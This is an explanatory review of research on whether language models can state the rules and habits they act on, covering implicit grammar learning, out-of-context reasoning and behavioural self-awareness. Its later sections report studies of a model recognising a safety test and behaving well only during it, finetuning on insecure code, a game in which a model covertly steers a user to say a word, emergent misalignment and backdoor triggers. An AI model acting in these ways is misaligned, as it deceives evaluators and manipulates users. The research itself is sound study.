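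A network can do quite abstract things without putting them into words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random tokens that followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. After two examples, the model completed a third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time. The tokens changed from one example to the next, so associations between particular words could not have helped. The model must have responded to which positions matched, and it did so without stating a rule.

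### Where the gap has closed

By 2023, GPT-4 had closed much of the gap between applying a rule and stating it on its best word rules, but more recent models still show a gap on harder material. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, on text adventures with hidden rules. In one of the eight tasks, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that will defeat it, and its role determines the colour. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures, then must fetch the right weapon for a new guardian. It must also describe the rule in answer to a separate question.

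Since a model could succeed by trying every weapon, Zheng and colleagues multiplied its success rate by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of attempts needed to try every possibility and *t* is the number the model used. With nine possibilities, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13 per cent on this combined score and by 30 per cent on describing the rule. Only seven people took part, so the margins are rough, but the models trailed people by more in describing the rules than in acting on them.

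Models that described a rule better also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.54 across models and tasks. Some models, especially Gemini, did fairly well on tasks whose rules they could hardly describe, but some of that success probably came from copying. With few weapons to choose from, a model can do well by picking one that appeared in the earlier adventures. In one task, success rose and fell with the chance that such a guess would be right, even as the examples revealed more of the rule. A model can therefore play fairly well and describe the rule poorly because it never learned the rule.

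Liu and colleagues almost completely closed the gap in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it on both tasks together. Before training, it labelled 64 per cent of items correctly and stated none of the rules. Afterwards, it labelled 98 per cent correctly and stated 97 per cent of the rules. It did nearly as well on kinds of rule that were not in its training data.

When trained on rule statements alone, the model stated 96 per cent of the rules, but its labelling fell to chance. Training on only one of the two tasks can evidently ruin performance on the other, which may partly explain why the GPT-3 that Sherburn and colleagues had trained to label could not state the rules. It is unclear whether the jointly trained Qwen's statements describe its labelling, because it may have learned two separate skills that both start from the examples in the prompt. One way to find out would be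 to change the activations that produce the labels and check whether the stated rule also changes.

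## Grammar that is followed but not stated

Long before language models, psychologists were comparing how well people can sort examples with how well they can explain their sorting. The best-known experiment, by Arthur Reber in 1967, used letter strings much like those in ArticulateRules. It started a dispute about whether people are unable to report what they have learned, and most of the arguments apply to models too.

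Reber's grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Anyone who follows the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a legal string. In a similar grammar from his later work, MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal but MXVT is not. Reber had some people memorise legal strings and others memorise random ones. He then told the first group that their strings had followed rules, and asked which of 44 new strings followed them too. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that this group sorted 79 per cent of the new strings correctly but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the rules unconsciously, and called this implicit learning.

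### Two demands on the question

Shanks and St. John doubted that Reber's participants had learned anything unconsciously. They argued that a poor answer is evidence of unconscious knowledge only if the question meets two criteria. It must be about the information that drives the person's performance (the information criterion), and it must bring out as much of the person's conscious knowledge as the performance test does (the sensitivity criterion).

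If the first of these is right, asking Reber's participants for rules may have been a mistake. A grammar like his makes some pairs of neighbouring letters common and others impossible, so someone who remembers the common pairs can beat chance without knowing any rules. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) gave one group whole strings to study and another group only the letter pairs from those strings. Both groups then sorted new strings about equally well, although the second group could not have learned a more complex rule from the pairs alone. People who had studied whole strings were bad at rejecting illegal strings made of legal pairs, though they still did better than chance. They also recognised the pairs from the strings they had studied. Only 3 of 25 seemed less familiar to them than any new pair.

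In a later experiment, Reber and Allen required participants to justify their answers as they sorted. Participants gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 answers, most often that a letter pair was or wasn't allowed. Reber and Allen still attributed the sorting to unconscious rules. Shanks and St. John interpret the result differently: participants had already reported much of what they were using, but the researchers were looking for something else.

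Sensitivity matters because people who freely describe what they know leave things out, which they may do because they are unsure of a detail or think it too trivial to mention. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, describes a case from a different task, in which people react to a target that moves around a screen in a hidden sequence. One team found that participants recognised the sequence no better than chance. Another team repeated the experiment but paid participants for each correct answer, and recognition was very good. Perruchet suspects that the first group hadn't tried hard enough at a tedious test.

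Some results do support Reber. In 1992, *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* compared 13 amnesic patients with 14 other people. The patients sorted new strings just as well but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. So sorting does not seem to need conscious memory of particular strings, though the patients might still have been able to report the letter pairs. In another experiment, people who had studied letter strings could tell which sequences of musical tones followed the same grammar. Knowing letter pairs cannot explain this, but the gain was only about 5 per cent. Shanks and St. John think the gain may have come from a simple rule that people could have reported, such as that the first two symbols always differ.

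Researchers have also asked people how confident they are in each answer. If people do better than chance while they believe they are guessing, or are no more confident when right than when wrong, their knowledge looks implicit. One study found no link between confidence and accuracy when people rated their confidence from 50 to 100. A second team got the same result with that scale, but people were reliably more confident in their correct answers when given only two levels of confidence.

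By 2008, Perruchet knew of no procedure that reliably produced learning without awareness. He did not rule out such learning, partly because the more sensitive tests of awareness can count unconscious knowledge as conscious. For example, someone may pick out an old string because it feels easy to read, without consciously remembering it.

### Signs of explicit and implicit learning

Other researchers look for signs in how people learn as well as in what they say. An explicit learner tries out rules until one works, while an implicit learner gradually becomes sensitive to many small cues. *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (2020) collects the signs that earlier studies had found:

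| Sign | Explicit learner | Implicit learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reports looking for a rule | Yes | No |
| Can state the correct rule | Yes | No |
| A correct statement goes with good performance | Yes | No |
| Improvement in accuracy | Sudden | Gradual |
| Change in response times | Sudden | Gradual |
| Scores across a group | Two clusters, high and low | One cluster |
| "Exactly one of green or square", compared with general resemblance to a small green square | Easier to learn | Less of an advantage, or harder |

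The same work tested most of these signs in nine experiments, in which 1,337 people learned patterns in made-up words. In eight of them, people who stated the rule correctly also did better on new words, at least under some conditions. The other signs had less support. Stating the rule correctly was associated with sudden improvement in three experiments and with a sudden change in response times in two. The last sign in the table was not supported in any of the four experiments that tested it, and two of them found the opposite of what was predicted.

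Experimenters can also push people towards explicit learning by giving feedback, telling them to look for a rule, or using features that are easy to name.

### Made-up plurals

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with three experiments designed for people. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason through a problem in hidden text before it answers.

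In the first experiment, the models read short stories containing nine invented nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber". Some nouns took the regular plural ending "-ka", and the rest took endings such as "-po" or "-lee". One version had five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the other had three regular nouns and six exceptions. The most frequent nouns were regular in both versions, so "-ka" was the most common ending in the text. The models then filled in the plurals of six new nouns, twice each. Afterward, Ma and Xu asked the models how they had chosen the endings and what patterns they had noticed. They ran each model 15 times on each version.

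| | Five regular nouns | Three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the stories that end in "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults' answers that use "-ka" | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini's answers that use "-ka" | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o's answers that use "-ka" | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| o3-mini runs that name "-ka" as regular | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o runs that name "-ka" as regular | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

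GPT-4o used "-ka" in up to 42 per cent of its answers and never correctly identified it as the regular ending. This does not necessarily show a habit it could not report, because the scoring may not meet the information criterion. Ma and Xu checked whether the model named their own regular ending, which may not have been the pattern it was following. In some runs, GPT-4o described both "-ka" and "-po" as regular, which would be a fair description of its behaviour if it had used both endings for the new nouns in those runs. Comparing each run's statement with its own answers, as Sherburn and colleagues did with their third score, would show whether the two matched. In the version with three regular nouns, GPT-4o used "-ka" so rarely that it had hardly any habit to report.

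Ma and Xu suggest that training for reasoning may have helped o3-mini learn implicitly in this task, but the results in the table look more like explicit learning. o3-mini used "-ka" for every new noun in some runs and hardly at all in others, so the scores form two clusters. In the version with three regular nouns, the runs that named "-ka" also tended to use it more (correlation 0.66). A simple explanation is that in some runs o3-mini worked out the rule in its hidden reasoning and then applied it. The clusters alone do not prove this, because the adults in the original study split in a similar way.

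### Made-up word order

The second experiment used four-word sentences such as "alt deech erd hift". "Alt" and "erd" are markers, and each must come before a word from its own group. "Deech" belongs with "alt" and "hift" with "erd", but the two phrases can come in either order. "Alt deech hift erd" is wrong because the second phrase is reversed, and "alt hift erd deech" is wrong because the words have swapped markers. The models read 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 more, half of them correct, without feedback.

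People almost never accepted a sentence with the words in the wrong order, but they often accepted one with swapped markers. The models never accepted an incorrect sentence of any kind, but they also rejected many correct ones. GPT-4o accepted only about 60 per cent of the correct sentences, so it was right about 80 per cent of the time overall. Because o3-mini rejected nearly everything, it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

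When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini how it had judged the sentences, it often answered that it had compared them with the ones it had read. In one run it explained that it had assumed a correct sentence "must match one of the examples". This report seems faithful, because a model that accepts only sentences it has seen will reject nearly all new ones, as o3-mini did. But it is not strong evidence of introspection, because an outsider could have drawn the same conclusion from the long series of "incorrect" answers in the conversation. There was also little skill to report, although when asked, o3-mini could correct almost all the faulty sentences by referring back to particular examples.

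GPT-4o's reports also matched its judgements in most respects. In every run, it distinguished the markers from the other words and described at least part of the word order. But it could not state in any run which words went with which marker, and it could not repair sentences with swapped markers, even though it had rejected all of them. It had also rejected about 40 per cent of the correct sentences, so strictness probably explains some of its rejections of swapped sentences, but not why it rejected all of them while accepting most of the correct ones.

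This is the best candidate for an unreported skill in the study, but it may have a simpler explanation. In one version of the language, each ordinary word follows only one marker, so a model could reject "alt hift" because it had never seen those two words together, without having sorted the words into groups. Asking which word comes before "hift" would test directly for knowledge of these pairs, which a general question about patterns may not reveal.

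### Letter strings with feedback

The third experiment was the closest to Reber's. The models judged 120 letter strings from one of two grammars and were told after each answer whether they were right. Each illegal string differed from a legal one by a single letter. In the easier grammar, for example, XXVJ was legal and XXTJ was not. Both models improved with practice and did better on the easier grammar, as people had in the original study. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini.

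Ma and Xu then asked seven direct questions, such as which letters were likely to come first, which could not appear twice in a row and which tended to follow "XT". The models also answered these better for the easier grammar, which they had learned better, as one would expect if the same knowledge lay behind their judgements and their answers. Ma and Xu call the questions a test of implicit knowledge, but by Shanks and St. John's standards they are closer to a good test of explicit knowledge, because they ask for the fragments that probably drove performance.

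A learner can do well on a small grammar by relying on fragments of its strings. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested language models on simple, randomly generated languages with the symbols a, b and c. They compared the models with programs that find earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and predict whatever came next. These programs outperformed every language model in the study, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5. A model that does well on a small grammar may therefore have learned little more than which symbols tend to occur together.

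Together, the three experiments are weak evidence of implicit learning in models, because the conditions mostly favoured explicit learning. In the first two, the opening instructions told the models that they would have to answer questions about the game at the end. In the third, the models were told that half the strings were ungrammatical and received constant feedback. The models also still had the examples in context when they answered the questions, whereas people in Reber's experiment had to rely on memory.

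Both experiments used small samples. The plural experiment had 15 runs but only three different orders of the stories, with five runs for each. Ma and Xu set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, so its runs with the same order would have been nearly identical, and its score of 0 out of 15 may be closer to 0 out of 3. The word-order experiment had only five runs for each version of the language.

### Sentences a model prefers and sentences it calls grammatical

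Models learn the grammar of real languages in training, so there are no examples in the prompt from which to work out an answer. Researchers can also measure this knowledge without asking the model anything. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn, and it is easier to work with as a sum of logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token *n* | all earlier tokens)

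The usual test compares two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, but these hardly differ within a pair.

A researcher can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers with their probabilities and found that the answers generally showed less grammatical knowledge. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the question moved further from predicting the next word. The pattern was similar for three kinds of prompt, in both English and Chinese.

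A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have learned the grammar, and Hu and Levy warn against treating such failures as conclusive. This is Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion in another setting. The model has to understand what "grammatical" means, compare two sentences and answer in the requested form, and it can fail at any of these steps. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that such extra demands can hide smaller models' abilities. The probability test avoids these demands but requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often restrict.

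"Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it from grammar books in its training data without drawing on the probabilities it assigns to sentences. So a mismatch between its answers and its probabilities is not necessarily a failure of introspection, and a match would not prove that it had introspected. If a model gives "The keys are" a higher probability than "The keys is" and also labels "The keys are" correct, both results may simply reflect correct English usage.

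*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) describes a test that separates these possibilities. It compares the answers of 21 open models, on grammar and on word prediction, with each model's own probabilities and with those of other models. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those more closely than they match the probabilities of another model that has learned nearly the same things. Suppose that models A and B both slightly prefer an odd but acceptable sentence, and both call it grammatical when asked. A's answer matches B's probabilities as well as its own, so the match shows nothing specific to A. Evidence of introspection would come from cases where A and B have different preferences and A's answers follow A's.

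Song, Hu and Mahowald found no evidence of this advantage. The models did well on grammar by both methods, but their answers did not show privileged access to their own probabilities. A model can judge English grammar accurately without being able to identify which sentences it is more likely to produce.

The test is hard to pass. If two models are almost identical, A has few preferences of its own to report, and a small advantage would be difficult to detect. If they are less alike, A's answers may match its own probabilities better only because the same training shaped both. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for a model's own explanations when observers predicted its decisions. Models may differ more in how they weigh a patient's symptoms than in which English sentences they prefer, so a model's own explanation could add more in the medical case.

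## A hidden city and hidden functions: facts inferred from training data

A model can answer a question about English grammar by drawing on grammar books in its training data. To rule out this kind of help, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on evidence for facts that no document stated. They gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and finetuned GPT-3.5 on statements about its location, for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney or lies north of Kinshasa. They then asked the model which city it was, without giving distances in the prompt or allowing written reasoning. GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities.

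### Evidence spread over thousands of documents

A single distance does little to identify a city, since the points 16,900 km from Sydney form a huge circle on the globe. A second distance narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which is correct. Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and by using only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city. Its average error was then 283 km for distances to other faraway cities that were not in the training data.

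The general design uses a hidden value *z*, here the identity of the city. Each training document depends on *z* but gives only partial evidence of it. The test questions also depend on *z* but take a different form, so practice on the training task does not directly help. In one test, the model had to pick which of five dishes was common in City 50337, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries. It gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

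The setup made the task easier for the models. Every prompt stated that a GPS company had encoded real cities as numbers. The experiment also used five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), because in earlier trials GPT-3.5 mistook a hidden Ankara for Istanbul even when it had distances to nearby Turkish cities. The 56 per cent therefore applies to cities that the model already tended to name.

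The models were also worse at predicting distances under 2,000 km, probably because they never had to produce such short distances in training. A model could therefore correctly identify the city as Paris and still misjudge its distance from nearby cities.

Drawing on training data in this way is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model can currently read. The hidden city is an inductive case, in which the model finds a pattern behind many observations. In a deductive case, the model combines facts it already knows, such as when it immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature from the year Taylor Swift was born. Evans presumes that the model combines these facts within the forward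 pass. With the hidden city, some of the reasoning may have happened during training, as the model found a compact way to store thousands of distances.

### From a description to a behaviour

The first study to define out-of-context reasoning tested the opposite direction, from statements to skills. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin", which answers in German. They then asked it to answer an English question as Pangolin, in a prompt that didn't mention German. They worried that a model might read about a safety test in training, recognise the test later and behave well only while it lasted.

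After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without finetuning. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17 per cent. The task was harder when the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, because the model had to combine a document about the maker with another about the chatbot, and the best model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, though they could not act on them. By contrast, the GPT-3 model that Sherburn and colleagues finetuned could classify strings but could not explain how it did so.

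Such knowledge can still affect behaviour substantially. Berglund and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, giving a small reward for positive reviews and one about ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models trained on documents about Pangolin soon wrote 88 per cent of their reviews in German, while models trained without those documents never found the larger reward.

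Models can also infer which sources are reliable. When one invented news source had usually been right about other chatbots, GPT-3 tended to repeat that source's description of a new chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this as inference to an explanation, in which the model infers that the source is reliable because that explains the rest of the training data.

### Ruling out a lucky guess

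GPT-3.5 might have answered "Paris" because it would say "Paris" for any city it couldn't identify. Treutlein and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the names. They measured how often the model gave the right answer for one code name when they had asked about another:

score = average over all names *i* of P(answer *i* | question about name *i*)

baseline = average over all names *i* of P(answer *i* | question about some other name *j*)

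A model that answers "Paris" to all five questions gets one city right and scores 20 per cent. Its baseline is also 20 per cent, because it always gives "Paris" for the wrong names and never gives the other four answers. To beat the baseline, a model has to match different answers to the right names. For multiple-choice questions about the cities, the researchers used GPT-3.5 without finetuning as the baseline, which shows any preference it already had among the options.

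### Learned well and stated badly

The other four tasks hid different kinds of value, and the models had more trouble stating some of them.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training document shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 19 functions such as *x* + 14, each with a random six-letter name | Usually one input and its output |
| Coins | The chance that each of four named coins lands heads | One flip |
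| Parity | Eight named variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even |
| Mixture of functions | Two functions out of five, with no names | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two |

On the parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the functions task, it had to define each function in code, which the researchers ran on a range of inputs. It could define most simple functions but struggled with those that multiply and then add, such as 3*x* + 2. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which it had never been trained to do.

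Very similar functions gave very different results. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign that it could define *x* + 5. It often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not say which. Models in a separate run could define *x* + 883, so the number did not have to be small or familiar. The researchers do not know why *x* + 5 failed, and the result may have been noise.

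The mixture task shows the widest gap between skill and report. GPT-3.5 matched the training data almost perfectly, giving each of its two functions about the right share of the probability. But when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did poorly, though better than its baseline. The scoring gave no credit for getting only one of the two right. Because there was no name to ask about, the researchers showed the model a training prompt with the outputs blanked out and asked which functions they could have used. By Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion, such an unusual question may not bring out everything the model learned.

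The coins required the model to combine the most evidence. Half the models trained on biased coins that landed on their favoured side 70 per cent of the time, and the other half on coins with an 80 per cent bias. To tell the two apart from *n* flips, an ideal observer would check whether the share of heads is above or below 75 per cent. That share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.43/√*n*. To be right nine times out of ten, the observer needs the 0.05 between the true bias and the cut-off to be about 1.28 standard deviations:

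*n* ≈ (1.28 × 0.43 / 0.05)² ≈ 121

Treutlein and colleagues calculated the minimum more exactly as 122 flips, each of which appears in its own document.

When asked whether a coin's bias was 70 or 80 per cent, every model preferred 80, including those trained on 70, so the answers didn't show which coin a model had seen. But the models trained on 80 assigned that answer a higher probability. From the probabilities alone, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by coin.

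The models exaggerated the coins' biases. When they predicted flips of a 70 per cent coin, they gave the favoured side a probability of about 82 per cent. A model that put this coin's bias at 80 per cent may therefore have reported its own behaviour fairly, even though the official answer was 70. Rescoring the models' written estimates against the exaggerated biases raised GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-3.5's, so the comparison was inconclusive.

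GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both. On coins, parity and mixtures, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage was in using or stating what it had learned.

### The same evidence in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without finetuning, putting up to 200 training documents in its prompt and asking the same questions. It did worse than the finetuned models on every task. On the city, coin and parity tasks, it essentially failed, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

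This helps explain how the finetuned models succeeded. They probably inferred the hidden values during training, rather than recalling some of their training documents when asked and working out the answer then. If GPT-3.5 can't work out the answer with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from memory.

This experiment is a poor basis for comparing finetuning with in-context learning in general. The finetuned models saw up to 32,000 relevant documents, while GPT-3.5's context window could hold only about 200. The researchers chose tasks that would show off out-of-context reasoning and did not try to improve the prompts. They also did not let the model reason in writing about the documents, although doing so might have made the city easy to find. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when given the distances in the prompt, but still not as well as the finetuned models.

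### One added vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what finetuning changes inside a network. They trained Gemma 3 12B on cities and functions from *Connecting the Dots*, using a common method called LoRA. It leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product adds a correction to a layer's output:

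output = *Wx* + *BAx*

The researchers trained the correction *BAx* in a single layer and compared its values at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Although the correction could in principle be different for every input *x*, nearly all 40 pointed along the same line. The training had in effect produced a steering vector, which the network adds in varying amounts.

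They then replaced LoRA with a single trained vector *v*, which they added to the activations wherever the code name appeared. This worked as well as LoRA or better on test questions about the city or function. Because *v* was the only change to the model, it must have caused both the better predictions and the model's ability to say what the code name stood for. Sherburn and colleagues had no such evidence that a stated rule and the sorting came from the same source.

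Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis to explain this. Before finetuning, the model already represents Tokyo in a form that other parts of the network can use, for example to name the city, place it on a map or list its food. Training on distances adds a vector that makes the code name activate this representation. The parts of the network that can name the city then receive the input they need, even though nothing in the training teaches the model to output "Tokyo".

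If that is right, a model should be able to state a fact easily when it already has a concept for it. This would explain why GPT-3.5 did well with famous cities and confused Ankara with Istanbul. It would also explain the trouble with mixtures, since few texts discuss "either *x* − 1 or 3*x*" as a unit and there was no code name to attach a vector to. Other results fit less well. A model is unlikely to have a ready-made concept of adding 883, and Gemma did well with 3*x* + 2, the kind of function that GPT-3.5 had trouble with.

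The evidence from inside the network also has gaps. In early layers, adding the difference between the activations for "London" and those for a code name makes the code name mean "London". But the trained vectors looked very different from that difference, and they varied between training runs. Among the words that each vector most directly promotes, the researchers found "cautious" and "lowering" for a vector trained on cautious choices, but nothing recognisable for the Tokyo vector. When they trained LoRA in every layer at once, Gemma almost completely failed the test questions about cities and functions. It is therefore uncertain whether the explanation applies to GPT-3.5, whose finetuning method OpenAI has not disclosed.

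Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues make a similarly small change to the model in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the embeddings of new words, which are the numbers the network looks up when it reads a token. They train on relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then test the model on pairs such as *a* and *c*.

### Chaining facts without writing

Naming a common food in City 50337 takes two steps, from the city to its country and from the country to a dish. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that models can fail completely at such two-step questions. They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned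 in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible cause is the order of the layers in which a network stores facts. A forward pass goes through the layers once, so the model has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores her birthplace. But Llama 3 8B still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained it to store the facts in the right order.

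The models often succeeded when only one fact was new. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The food question also involved only one new fact, because GPT-3.5 learned about the city in finetuning but had learned about French cooking earlier. The models also succeeded when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document.

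Newer models are much better at chaining facts they already know. At the turn of 2026, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent, apparently by giving it more room to compute. Greenblatt used a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning in writing, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning slipped through.

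### Confident and wrong

The process that lets a model infer true facts can also produce false ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five open models on invented people, some of whom lived in Paris and spoke French. Raul also lived in Paris, but the training data didn't include his language, and the models correctly inferred that he spoke French. But when the other Parisians wrote code in Java, the models tended to infer that Raul did too. Four examples of each pairing could be enough to produce these inferences.

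To measure this, Huang and colleagues ranked the intended answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairs. A model that could only narrow the answer to the five programming languages would average 2, so the higher averages show little or no inference, but most were clearly below 2.

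They explain both kinds of inference with a much simpler network that has only one layer. Its weights work roughly like a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each answer. The rows for most Parisians have high scores under both "Paris" and "French", while Raul's row needs a high score only under "Paris". Training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. This norm tends to be low when a few patterns account for all the rows, so reusing the "Paris and French" pattern for Raul keeps the norm low, as does reusing a "Paris and Java" pattern. This happens whether or not living in Paris is a good reason to expect French or Java.

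When a model clearly states something it has inferred, that is therefore weak evidence that the inference is sound. Treutlein and colleagues could check the answer "Paris" because they had chosen the city. Developers who remove dangerous information from training data would need another way to check the answers a model infers from the remaining hints.

Sometimes it is unclear what a model has inferred. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some replies defended the rating,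 some contradicted it, and others made no sense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" as an explanation of a top score for supporting abortion.

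## Habits acquired in finetuning

Finetuning can also give a model a habit, such as taking gambles. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe such a habit when its training data never does. They finetuned models on examples of risky choices, on insecure code, or on behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger, and then asked the models about themselves. They called the ability to answer correctly "behavioural self-awareness".

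Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could not have repeated a description from the training data, which showed risky choices but never called the model risk-seeking. They also could not have worked out the answer from examples of their choices, as an outsider might, because the questions included none. The models still described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that either the models had some access to their own tendencies, or the training that made them choose risk may also have made them call themselves risk-seeking.

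### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, and another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned a game called Make Me Say, in which it had to get the other player to say "ring" or "spring" without using the word or giving away its aim. The researchers then asked the models direct questions. For example, they asked the first model whether it preferred risk or safety, and gave the third a list of ten words and asked which one it wanted the user to say.

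They wanted to know how little training would produce correct answers. LoRA, the finetuning method that Wang and colleagues used on hidden cities, adds a small trained part called an adapter. In a rank-1 adapter, the two matrices shrink to a single column *b* and a single row *a*:

output = *Wx* + *b*(*a* · *x*)

The number *a* · *x* depends on the input, but the correction always lies along the direction *b*. A steering vector is even simpler because it adds the same correction every time. The table gives the percentage of answers that Bozoukov and colleagues counted as self-aware.

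| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One trained steering vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The rank-1 scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each habit. Even so, one vector did about as well as a much larger change.

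A model may be able to report that it takes risks without representing risk-taking as its own habit. If a vector pushes the model towards the concept of risk, the model will choose more gambles and will also say "risk" when offered the words "risk" and "safety", much as Wang and colleagues' vector for caution promoted the word "cautious". Asking the model the same questions about somebody else would help test this explanation. If it also described its users as gamblers, it would simply be saying "risk" more often.

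Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general self-awareness vector but did not find one. When they trained the same base model on risky choices and on insecure code, the two sets of vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Vectors for one habit produced self-aware answers about the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. This fits the mundane explanation that each vector encodes one habit and the words that go with it.

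Self-descriptions can at least change when behaviour changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, for example on wrong answers to trivia questions. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause this and then on data known to reverse it. The harmful models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired models rated themselves. This shows that the ratings carry information about behaviour, though a model that produces more harmful text of every kind might also produce more of it about itself.

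### A habit without its trigger

Many habits that worry developers appear only under rare conditions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found that even advanced models could not name their own triggers after ordinary finetuning.

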